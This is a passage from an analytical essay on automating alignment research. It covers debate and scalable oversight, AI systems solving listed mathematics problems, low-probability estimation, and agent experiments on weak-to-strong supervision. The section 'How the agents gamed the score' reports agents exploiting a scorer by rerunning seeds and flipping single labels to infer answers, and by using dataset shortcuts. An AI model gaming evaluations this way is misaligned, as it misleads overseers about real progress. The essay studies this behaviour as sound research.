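### Breaking a hard judgement into easier ones

The second remedy is scalable oversight, which aims to split a judgement that people can't make reliably into smaller ones that they can, often with help from other AI systems. In debate, for example, the judge may only have to settle the single point on which the two sides' disagreement depends.

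Experiments have exposed a weakness in debate. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. She found and fixed several flaws in the rules, but then got stuck on obfuscated arguments, in which even the honest side couldn't find the mistake. Irving said there is still no good solution, and that other forms of scalable oversight may have the same problem. Current AI systems also lose accuracy after a couple of exchanges, so researchers may learn little from testing them about debates between much stronger systems.

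An overall safety assessment adds two difficulties. First, some of the smaller judgements remain fuzzy, such as how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the system developers want to deploy. Splitting the task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Second, the judgements must be combined. In the earlier example, people could judge all five tests correctly and still not know whether the combined risk was 0.032% or 5%. Debate and similar methods have no satisfactory way to combine the judgements.

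Irving and his co-author Jacob Pfau have since helped found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to invest heavily in automated alignment research. It will combine experiments with mathematical theory, partly so that each can reveal false progress the other misses. This is a sensible response to correlated errors, since a proof and an experiment usually fail for different reasons. However, the proofs will be about simplified models of AI, and the founders are not confident that automation will work in time.

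### Tests of the two remedies

A convincing test of either remedy needs fuzzy tasks with known answers. Researchers could give non-experts problems that only experts can grade, and let half of the non-experts use the new method. Those using it should reach the right answer more often than the others, even as the problems get harder. To test generalisation, developers could train an agent only on easy problems and check whether it does well on harder ones they had kept back.

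How an agent combines evidence needs its own test. Suppose researchers have 200 groups of five events, and all five go wrong in about 5% of the groups, or ten. An agent that treated the events as independent, each with a 20% chance of going wrong, would put the chance of all five going wrong at 0.032% and expect almost no such groups. A few hundred groups are enough to catch this mistake. Confirming that a risk is as low as 0.032% is much harder, because it would take about 3,000 groups to expect even one failure.

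*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* provides some early evidence that most of the models it tested take some account of whether their sources depend on each other. But they also weighted messages by their supposed author, even when nothing confirmed who had written them. An agent like this could mistake ten reports from one source for ten independent reports if somebody had labelled them as independent.

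Tests with planted errors are better at showing that a method fails than that it works. Reviewers who miss planted errors will probably miss subtler ones too. But even if they find every planted error, the papers could still contain mistakes that the people planting errors would never have thought of.

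## Evidence from mathematics on the value of open-problem lists

Mathematicians wrote down thousands of open problems before any AI system could attempt them, and in 2026 AI systems solved many of them. This makes mathematics the best available test of whether writing problems down increases what AI systems produce. The test is imperfect because a strong enough system might have found the same problems without a list.

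### Thomas Bloom's list

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems, often with a small cash prize. They were scattered across more than 1,000 papers, and it was hard to tell which had been solved. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website for his own use. When Erdős had stated a problem unclearly, Bloom worked out the most sensible version, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In August 2025 he added a comment section, where amateurs and professionals began to work together.

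MICDE's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas*, a University of Michigan project to build a similar list for other sciences, reports that the site listed 1,217 problems by 24 July 2026 and marked 555 as solved. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* gives 576 of 1,221 for 17 October. Both totals include many problems that people solved without AI, so neither measures AI's contribution. From the start of 2024 to August 2025, before the wave of AI solutions, 111 problems changed from open to solved, and some of those changes only recorded an old proof that somebody had rediscovered.

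AI systems have also found old proofs. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported running Gemini on 700 problems marked open. It solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns that 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, since it combines new solutions with ones found in the literature, and some of the 700 problems weren't actually open.

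Wrongly listing solved problems as open also wastes the effort of people using AI. On Christmas Day 2025 an undergraduate, Kevin Barreto, posted what he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an open Erdős problem. A few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem himself in 1977.

### Nine statements out of 353

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, made a more systematic attempt. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Contributors to an open-source library had already translated part of Bloom's list into Lean, and the Google DeepMind team ran its agent on all 353 statements available. The agent works roughly as follows:

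1. It receives a file with the exact statement and a gap where the proof should be.
2. A language model drafts a proof, usually with smaller gaps in it.
3. Lean reports any errors, and the model revises the draft. The model can also send a gap to AlphaProof, a system that specialises in Lean proofs.
4. Other models rank the unfinished drafts, so that later attempts can build on the most promising ones.
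5. The agent stops when Lean accepts a complete proof, or after 3,000 rounds of work.

The agent resolved nine statements in 353 attempts, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine came from questions that had been open for 56 years. If each attempt cost $300, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per success counting failures.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count the nine statements as seven problems, of which the agent unambiguously resolved four. The other successes were parts or variants of a problem, or depended on how one reads the question.

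Some of the difficulty came from ambiguous problem statements. Two problems involved the "density" of a set, roughly the share of whole numbers that belong to it, which mathematicians define in several ways. The agent found proofs for one definition, the team decided that another made more sense, and the agent then solved the corrected versions too. In a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green, the agent solved the case of real numbers, but Green explained that he had meant complex numbers. Lean can guarantee that a proof matches the formal statement, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

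### Problems with their own checking program

Each problem in Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath: Open Problems comes with a verifier, a program that can check a proposed answer even though nobody knows the answer yet. This works when the answer is an object that is hard to find but easy to check.

One of the problems asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a square grid with 668 rows and columns, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. There are 2<sup>446,224</sup> ways to fill the grid, so nobody can try them all. But a program can quickly check a finished grid by comparing its 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026 a researcher from Anthropic reported a solution, crediting three people and Claude, and Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI.

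Most verifiers take a lot of work to build. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose the problems and an editorial board judges whether a solution would interest other mathematicians. Somebody then writes the verifier, sometimes with specialised software, and tests it on versions of the problem with known solutions. Paying mathematicians is the project's main cost, and Epoch sells access to the verifiers to help cover it.

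Even so, some verifiers turned out to be faulty. In July Epoch removed two problems because their verifiers might not recognise a correct solution. In September it dropped another because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the program to check.

The format also excludes most of mathematics. A verifier can confirm that an object has certain properties, but it can't check an ordinary proof of a general statement or confirm that no such object exists. Epoch thinks that 10% to 40% of its problems have no solution the verifier could accept. The Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, could have entered the benchmark only as a request for a counterexample, and Epoch left it out because mathematicians didn't expect one to exist. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the hypothesis using internal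 Claude models. The proof is the most famous AI result in mathematics, but the benchmark's verifier could not have checked it.

*FrontierMath Erdős* covers a wider range of problems by using Lean, where a model can prove or disprove a conjecture. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026, looking for those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. Epoch AI (2026) now lists 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by anyone, with or without AI. The gap suggests that the result of a $300 attempt does little to predict how long a problem will stay open.

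### Statement, checker and attention

A successful list gives AI systems precise problem statements and draws people's attention to the problems. Some lists also provide a way to check answers. These benefits usually occur together, but the record gives some idea of how much each one helps.

Open problems are more common than precise statements of them. Left to Solve's *57,410 open math problems, attacked by AI agents* is a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on an open problem, and only 1,939 of its problems, about 3%, have a statement in Lean. The availability of formal statements also determined which Erdős problems Tsoukalas and colleagues attempted. They took every one that somebody had formalised, regardless of how interesting it was.

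AI systems can now do much of the translation into formal statements. For a second test, Tsoukalas and colleagues had Gemini translate 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition gave the correct opening terms of its sequence. It then proved 44 conjectures that passed a manual review. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, an AI pipeline wrote 18 of the formal statements and Bloom reviewed them all. In both cases, the human work moved from writing statements to checking them.

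The Lean checker probably contributed more than the agent's elaborate design. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the nine solved statements to a much simpler agent that only alternated between a language model and Lean. It solved all nine, but cost more on the hardest. Lean also guarded against errors that appeared in the failed attempts. The agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into one unproved step that restated the original question, and it relied on supposedly published theorems that didn't exist.

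Without a checker, experts have to find faults in solutions by reading them. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on ten unpublished research problems and recruited 30 mathematicians to grade 39 solutions. For seven of the problems, at least one system earned a passing grade. The mathematicians repeatedly saw solutions that explained routine steps in great detail but skipped over the hardest ones.

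That much refereeing is hard to repeat for hundreds of results. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-written papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof, which leaves more than 200 for people to read. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Bloom complains of AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that nobody has read or will read.

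Attention matters most for problems that people had forgotten. Bloom writes that many of the Erdős problems AI has solved were obscure until his website popularised them, and that the solutions made straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He was surprised that, before May 2026, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, even though several AI companies were working on the list.

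A list of open problems probably adds most where few people would otherwise look. If agents solve 30% of the problems they attempt, the effect of a list depends on how many more problems it leads them to attempt. Out of 100 famous problems, they might attempt 95 without a list and all 100 with one, so the list adds 1.5 solutions. Out of 100 obscure problems, they might attempt 5 without a list and 95 with one, so the list adds 27. These numbers are invented, and famous problems are usually harder. In mathematics, the problems few people look at also tend to be less important.

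Attention from AI systems can also discourage mathematicians from working on listed problems. Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, stopped trying to solve more once AI systems began solving them.

### What would have happened without the lists

The strongest evidence that AI systems don't need a curated list comes from famous problems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) writes that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and calls the Riemann hypothesis arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Mathematicians and language models would have known about that problem even if Bloom had never built a website. The same is true of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which OpenAI disproved. It concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, and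 had been well known since 1946.

However, people had already stated each of these problems clearly enough for others to cite, often decades earlier. The results are therefore good evidence that AI can solve problems without a new list, but they don't test whether AI can make progress when no one has stated the problems.

In OpenAI's October release, the model received about 4,000 problems and produced results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten, so outsiders can't tell how much preparation went into the rest. The wording of a prompt can matter a lot. Barreto found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if he told it that nobody knew the answer, so he learned to make problems sound easier than they were.

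Comparing results before and after the list doesn't settle it either. Bloom added his comment section in August 2025, and hobbyists began to run batches of problems through GPT-5.2 that December. Better models, more users and a better website all arrived within months of each other. People also announce successes more often than failures, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, so nobody knows how many attempts the successes took.

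Bloom could have tested whether his list helped agents solve problems by publishing a random half of it and withholding the rest for a year. Agents with access to Erdős's papers could still have found the withheld problems. If they had solved as many of those as of the published ones, the list would have added nothing. To separate the effect of listing a problem from the effect of formalizing it, he would also have needed to publish some problems with a Lean statement and others with only Erdős's original wording. It is too late to run this test on the Erdős problems, but researchers in another field could run it on a new list.

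AI systems have started to make lists themselves. Language models ranked the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) by comparing them in pairs. This replaces some of an editor's work, though most of the problems are well-known human ones. Computers can also pose problems. In 1996, the program Graffiti generated one of the conjectures that the DeepMind agent later proved. It is much less clear whether AI can pose problems that mathematicians would care about. Abouzaid and colleagues consider posing such problems at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for how to test whether AI can do it.

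### Turning gaps in safety arguments into problems

Most technical problems in alignment are like the obscure Erdős problems, which few people would attempt unless somebody put them on a list. None is as well known among alignment researchers as the Riemann hypothesis is among mathematicians. This is a reason to expect good lists to add more in alignment than they did for famous problems in mathematics.

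In its 2025 research agenda, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team proposed a way to produce lists of open problems. The team would sketch safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe, and look for the steps that nobody can yet justify. It would then turn these gaps into well-defined subproblems in existing fields, such as theoretical computer science, and fund specialists there who had never worked on alignment.

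The institute's sketch for debate shows how this works. It argues that a system trained by debate is safe if four things are true:

- The system has become good at debating.
- Being good at debate means that it is mostly honest.
- It stays honest after deployment.
- People use it only where a few mistakes are tolerable.

Good debating doesn't guarantee honesty, because a dishonest debater might still win with an obfuscated argument. A complexity theorist can work on a precise version of this problem: whether there are rules under which the honest debater always wins without needing far more computing power than its opponent. Neither a theorist nor an AI agent needs an opinion about AI risk to attempt it.

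AI systems are already strong in mathematics. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. For mathematical alignment problems, the shortage may soon be of good problem statements rather than of solvers.

A proof settles less in alignment than it does in mathematics. A proof of an Erdős conjecture answers the question Erdős asked, but a theorem about debate helps with safety only if real AI systems come close enough to its assumptions about the debaters and the judge, which Lean can't check. The Michigan project requires each problem on its list to have a stated question, a form for the answer and a plausible way to verify it. Many alignment problems would fail the verification requirement.

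### Low-probability estimation

Low-probability estimation, which researchers at ARC have developed, is one of the clearest alignment problems of this kind. Given a model *M*, a precise distribution *D* of inputs and a yes-or-no property *C* of the output, the task is to estimate

*p* = Pr[*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1], where *x* is drawn from *D*,

when *p* is too small to measure by running the model on random inputs.

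Suppose a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion. A million random tests would miss this 99.9% of the time, but the model would fail about ten times in ten billion requests. Zero failures in *n* tests only lets us conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For a million tests, that still allows about 30,000 failures in ten billion requests.

One solution is importance sampling, which means testing the model mostly on suspicious inputs and correcting for how rare they are. Say the dangerous inputs make up one in a billion ordinary requests but one in ten of the tests. Each failure then counts for 10<sup>−9</sup> ÷ 10<sup>−1</sup> = 10<sup>−8</sup>. If 100 out of 1,000 tests fail, the estimate is 0.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>−9</sup>, which matches the true rate. But this works only if the testers can find the dangerous inputs, and they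 might miss a well-hidden trigger.

Another method, activation extrapolation, avoids that search. Researchers run the model on ordinary inputs, record its internal activity and estimate from the spread of values how often the rare behaviour would occur. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton compared the two methods on very small language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). The rare event was the output of a particular next word or word fragment. Importance sampling did better, and both methods beat ordinary random sampling.

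Wu and Hilton could grade the methods because their models were small enough to run more than four billion times, which gave them a close approximation of the true answer. The problem is therefore precisely stated, and answers can be checked on small models, but nobody can check them this way on a frontier model. For real use, developers would also have to define *C* and *D*, and formally defining a catastrophic action is much harder than naming a word. A wrong definition would be the same kind of mistake as choosing the wrong meaning of "density", with worse consequences.

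### Anthropic's list and the missing solutions

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) lists research directions such as monitoring AI systems, making them resist jailbreaks and finding out whether their written reasoning reflects how they reach an answer. These are useful suggestions for a person choosing a project, but most don't specify what would count as a solution. An agent would first have to turn the direction into a problem, which Africa considers the hardest step to automate.

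As of early December 2026, no AI system appears to have fully solved a problem from either organisation's list. The nearest case is weak-to-strong supervision, a problem on Anthropic's list that became suitable for agents after researchers defined a score for it.

This is weak evidence that AI can't solve such problems. OpenAI got 372 results by giving its model about 4,000 mathematical problems, and no company seems to have reported a comparable attempt on alignment theory. At the $300 per-problem limit that Adamczewski and Bloom used, trying 100 formal alignment problems would cost at most $30,000 per model, but finding 100 whose solutions would matter for safety would cost much more.

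## What AI agents did with a scored alignment problem

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI turned weak-to-strong supervision into a clearly stated problem with a score. Over the next two years, people published methods, theory and negative results on it. In 2026, a team at Anthropic gave the problem to nine AI agents, which raised the score far above what two researchers had reached. The score is a proxy for whether people can supervise AI systems smarter than they are, which nobody can test yet. The value of the agents' work therefore depends on how much of the gain remains when the data, the models and the purpose change.

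### How the problem got its score

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, started from a weakness in the usual way of aligning language models, which is to reward behaviour that people rate highly. This works only if people can tell good behaviour from bad. If a superhuman model wrote a million lines of complicated code, they might not know whether it was safe to run. The team had no superhuman model to experiment on, so it let a small model play the part of the people:

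1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. This is the weak teacher, and some of its labels are wrong.
2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well the student could have done.

The score is the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*)

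Here *W* is the teacher's accuracy, *S* is the student's, and *C* is the accuracy of the copy that learned from correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the copy gets 80%. A student that gets 70% has a PGR of 0.5. A student that repeats all the teacher's mistakes gets 60% and scores 0, and one that gets only 55% scores −0.25.

A student can beat its teacher because it has often learned how to do the task in pre-training, and the teacher only has to bring that knowledge out. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, Burns and colleagues raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 by rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed. They had much less success on the data OpenAI used to teach ChatGPT which answers people prefer. Plain training usually gave a PGR of about 0.1 on that data, and OpenAI's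 *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) reports that the confidence method didn't work on it.

OpenAI released the code and offered $10 million in grants for work on aligning superhuman AI, with a special interest in this problem. Because the team checked its methods against the correct answers many times, it kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development and used them only at the end, a good example for anyone who develops methods against a score. The team warned that before trusting a method with a superhuman model, people would need to understand when and why it works, in addition to seeing strong benchmark results.

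Other researchers could start straight away. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, repeated the experiment with openly available models. Student models beat their teachers on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. But most of the group's attempts to widen the lead failed, including retraining the student on its own predictions and dropping labels that looked doubtful. The group suggested that plain training might already bring out nearly all the strong model's knowledge of these tasks. In theoretical work, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's errors and concludes that the main limits are the teacher's quality and the danger of training on its labels for too long.

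### Preparing the problem for agents

Wen and colleagues therefore had a definition, a score, code and several methods to beat. Two members of the team, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also worked on the 2023 paper. The team still had to rebuild much of the artifact before agents could use it.

The team made three new sets of yes-or-no questions. In one, the model picks which of two chat answers people preferred. In the other two, it judges whether a solution is correct, with one set covering mathematics problems and the other coding problems. Each set has an ordinary test and a second test on different or harder material. For chat, the training examples came from two public collections and the second test from two others. The team also removed some patterns that would have given the answers away. For example, it used equal numbers of right and wrong coding solutions at every level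 of difficulty, so that a model couldn't use difficulty to guess the answer.

The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has eight times as many. The performance gap between them was large enough to measure, and a training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on the chat data and reached a best PGR of 0.23.

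Then the team started nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, each with an isolated workspace and a short, vague research direction. The agents could post findings on a shared forum and copy each other's code. They couldn't see the correct answers, so they sent their predictions to a remote scorer, which returned a PGR. They could submit predictions as often as they liked.

After five days and 800 agent-hours, the best PGR was 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human researchers $150 an hour in a later study of ten alignment failures, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. At that rate, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800. So the two efforts probably cost similar amounts, and the agents achieved much more.

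The comparison is uneven, though. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent anything and worked about seven times as many hours. A more informative comparison would give two people several months and the same freedom.

### One of the agents' methods

One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong. It works roughly as follows:

1. Put each question to the untrained strong model in several wordings, with the two answers in both orders, and measure how strongly it prefers one answer.
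2. Use those preferences and the teacher's confidence to estimate how often the teacher is right on questions of that kind.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the strong model's own preference to get a probability that each answer is correct.
4. Train the strong model on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels.
5. Use the trained model to estimate the teacher's errors again, and repeat the process.

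Suppose the strong model puts the chance that answer A is better at 70%, but the teacher has chosen B. If the teacher is right on 60% of such questions, the chance that A is better is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.61,

so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 0.21 and the teacher's choice stands. And if the strong model has no preference, the teacher's choice stands whenever the teacher does better than a coin toss. The method can therefore correct labels only where the untrained strong model already leans towards the right answer.

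Wen and colleagues found most of the agents' ideas simple and intuitive but called a few alien. Their example is a method called overlap density, which keeps the half of the training data where the teacher's labels best fit the way the strong model groups similar examples. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (Shin, Cooper and Sala, 2024) had already introduced overlap density as a measure of how many examples contain both a pattern that the weak model can learn and a harder one that only the strong model can. That paper also used the measure to choose training data, but with a different procedure. Another of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, starts from a published technique for finding a direction in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones.

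The agents therefore probably drew on published human methods as well as the score. The experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without that literature.

### From chat to code to a production model

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding. They could adjust each method's settings but couldn't add or remove parts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the experiment, gives the scores. The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using the system Anthropic trains its own products with.

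| Test | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chat preferences, where the agents worked | Best | PGR 0.97 |
| Mathematics | Best | PGR 0.94 |
| Mathematics | Second | PGR 0.75 |
| Coding | Best | PGR 0.47 |
| Coding | Second | Made results worse |
| Chat helpfulness, with Claude Sonnet 4 | Estimating the teacher's errors | Gain of 0.5 points, within noise |

The agents' best method kept almost all of its score on mathematics. On coding it lost half its score but still did twice as well as the best human-tuned method. This is good evidence that the agents had found something more general than a trick for one dataset. But the teacher and the student were the same two small models throughout, so these results don't show whether the method works on other models.

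The trial with Claude Sonnet 4 is harder to interpret because the two accounts differ. Anthropic says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it used the method for estimating the teacher's errors, which had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues' account is longer and more specific, and the team tried only one idea at this scale, so the trial probably didn't test the method that reached 0.97.

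The trial failed because the untrained model's preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect this was their own fault, since they asked the model only for a one-letter choice and it might have shown clearer preferences if they had let it reason first. The second method had failed on coding for a similar reason. It relied on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much worse on code. Both failures suggest that anyone who wants to reuse such a method should first check whether the new model's untrained answers are good enough. That check takes little work and would be worth publishing with the method.

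A success with Claude Sonnet 4 would still have left a large gap between the experiment and the real problem. Burns and colleagues named two differences in 2023 that could make their results too optimistic:

- Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes. A model in training might learn to repeat human errors instead of giving its own best answer. Today's students have trouble imitating a weak teacher's errors, and the larger ones did so less often.
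- Today's strong models have read a great deal of human writing about tasks like these. It may be harder to bring out knowledge that no person has ever written down.

The agents' experiment has both differences, and PGR can't measure how much they matter. When a 4-billion-parameter model ignores the mistakes of a much smaller one, that is weak evidence that a superhuman model would ignore ours. Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether the results are similar when, for example, third-graders supervise the strongest available models. That kind of experiment would be a better artifact to give the next team of agents than another set of chat preferences.

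### How the agents gamed the score

Wen and colleagues had worked hard to make the datasets difficult to game, but none of them predicted how the agents would do it. In mathematics, some agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often right, so they could ignore the teacher. In coding, agents grouped solutions that probably came from the same language model and worked out which groups were more often correct. They also ran the code to see whether it worked.

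Other agents exploited the scorer by training the same method many times with different random starting points and keeping the result that happened to score best. They also changed one uncertain answer at a time and used the change in score to work out the correct label.

By a rough calculation, luck alone could raise the best PGR from 100 runs by about 0.125. If the accuracy of identical runs varies with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of 100 will on average be about 2.5 points above the mean, and each point adds 0.05 to the PGR in the earlier example. This couldn't explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily determine which of two good methods ranks first. The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents received scores on the test questions without limit. The 0.94 on mathematics is more convincing, since the agents didn't develop the method on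 those questions.

The team detected and disqualified the entries that took shortcuts on mathematics and coding. It also tried to fix the weaknesses, but the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks.

A second test on different or harder material, a common guard against shortcuts, didn't work here either. On mathematics and coding, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on the second test, presumably because it contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend letting agents develop their methods on several subjects at once, and testing those methods on entirely new datasets. Chen and colleagues built their later study this way, with several benchmarks for the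 agents to improve on and another that they never saw.

A new dataset also no longer counts as unseen once researchers have used it to choose between methods, so maintaining a problem like this includes making new tests.

### Broad directions helped and ready-made ideas didn't

The nine agents each started from a different direction. One was told to combine weak-to-strong supervision with unsupervised elicitation, which means drawing out what a model knows without labels (Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 454*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark). Another was told to use interpretability tools, and a third to give some training examples more weight than others.

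For comparison, the team ran nine agents without assigned directions. They soon converged on a few similar ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions. The team measured this by having Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families and calculating

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>,

where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of agents working on family *i*. If nine agents work on nine different families, *H* is 3.17 bits. If six work on one family and three on another, it is 0.92, and if all nine work on the same one it is 0. With assigned directions *H* stayed high, and without them it fell quickly.

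The agents without directions still reached almost three times the human baseline, or a PGR a little below 0.69. So a few short instructions may have added about 0.3 to PGR over hundreds of hours of AI work. If so, this supports the multiplicative model, in which a small amount of human guidance makes a lot of AI labour more productive. But the comparison used only one team of agents in each condition, so luck could account for some of the difference.

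More detailed guidance worsened the agents' results. In preliminary runs, Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large number of specific ideas in advance for the agents to carry out. Too many were of the same kind, and many that sounded well founded did not work. An agent that chose its own ideas would have dropped these after the first bad result. A fixed sequence of steps also hurt, because it pushed agents into a full experiment before they had tested the assumption behind it. Without a fixed sequence, agents tended to run a quick, small test first.

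These results are evidence against handing agents a long list of ready-made experiments, at least for a problem where they can get a score within hours. We can infer less from them about Hobbhahn's advice that researchers spend more time writing proposals, because Claude wrote the ideas here. It also isn't clear that assigning directions helps in general. In the study by Chen and colleagues, neither starting from a human researcher's idea nor exploring a wider range of ideas improved the agents' results.

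### Is evaluation design the new bottleneck?

Wen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. They think researchers now need to find measures on which agents can reliably improve their scores without overfitting (finding methods that work only on the data at hand). Anthropic adds that many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of research taste, the sense of which ideas will work.

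Their own experiment supports this for problems that already have a score. Nine agents tried more ideas in five days than two people could have, and most of what went wrong involved the tests. Mathematics and coding were too easy to game, so the team had the agents work on chat instead. The scorer leaked information, and the second tests missed shortcuts they should have caught.

People chose the problem, built the datasets, selected two models with a suitable gap between them, noticed the gaming and decided which results to believe. All of this work would remain even if agents learned to choose good research directions. Clark wrote that proposing directions was the only meaningful role people still had in this research, which leaves out most of what they did.

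The conclusion is much weaker for research without a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. They did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejecting both.

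Some of the failures came from poor evaluation. The agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings, which better tests might have prevented. But the agents also failed to use much of the feedback they had. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers pointed out many of the problems that the human authors later raised, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed course, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. These are problems with how the agents do research, and better evaluation alone wouldn't fix them.

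Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the submissions. The agents might also do better with a newer model, although repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures. For now, designing evaluations seems to be the bottleneck for problems that can have a trustworthy score, and one of several bottlenecks for other problems. Kirgis and colleagues themselves class the weak-to-strong experiment with the automatically scored tasks.

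Wen and colleagues hope to get around this limit. If agents found a method of weak-to-strong supervision that worked in general, developers could use it to train AI systems on fuzzier tasks, such as planning a research project, where people are the weak teachers. That is a good reason to have chosen this problem over another with an equally clear score. But developers couldn't use PGR to check whether the method had worked, because calculating it requires a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers, which people can't reliably supply for the fuzzy tasks that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. EleutherAI likewise concluded from its own experiments that even if a model happens to generalise correctly, confirming this requires a more reliable source of correct answers than ordinary human supervision.

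## What AI agents did with alignment benchmarks

In the weak-to-strong experiment, people supplied both the score and a few broad research directions, and both seemed to help. A larger study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, separates their effects better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents public benchmarks for ten common alignment failures and compared the agents' methods with ideas from experienced researchers. Agents did not do measurably better when they started from one of those ideas, but the results depended heavily on which benchmarks and checks people had chosen.

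### Ten failures and three kinds of test

Each failure is a specific behaviour of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. For each one, the team put together three kinds of test:

- Three to five benchmarks that the agents tried to improve on. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, disguise harmful requests in three ways: with a string of odd characters, as role-play, or by rewording them.
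- One hidden benchmark that the agents never saw. It measures the same failure in a new setting. For prompt injection, the hidden test has the model use tools as an agent.
- Three capability benchmarks, covering general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions, to catch methods that make a model safer but much less useful.

Choosing the benchmarks took a fair amount of human work. The researchers read about 25 examples and 25 model answers from each candidate to check that the labels were right and that the test brought out the failure. They used a benchmark only if the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, and for each failure they chose the model with the most room to improve. This makes progress easier to measure, but the results are less informative about models with little left to fix.

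Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a shared survey of published methods. Each agent proposed training methods, describing each one in a short paper and submitting the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the trained model. Agents could read each other's results and reuse each other's code. They weren't allowed to train on benchmark questions or on answers from Claude or any other stronger model.

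### Why one unimproved benchmark gives a score of zero

For each benchmark, the team calculated the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed:

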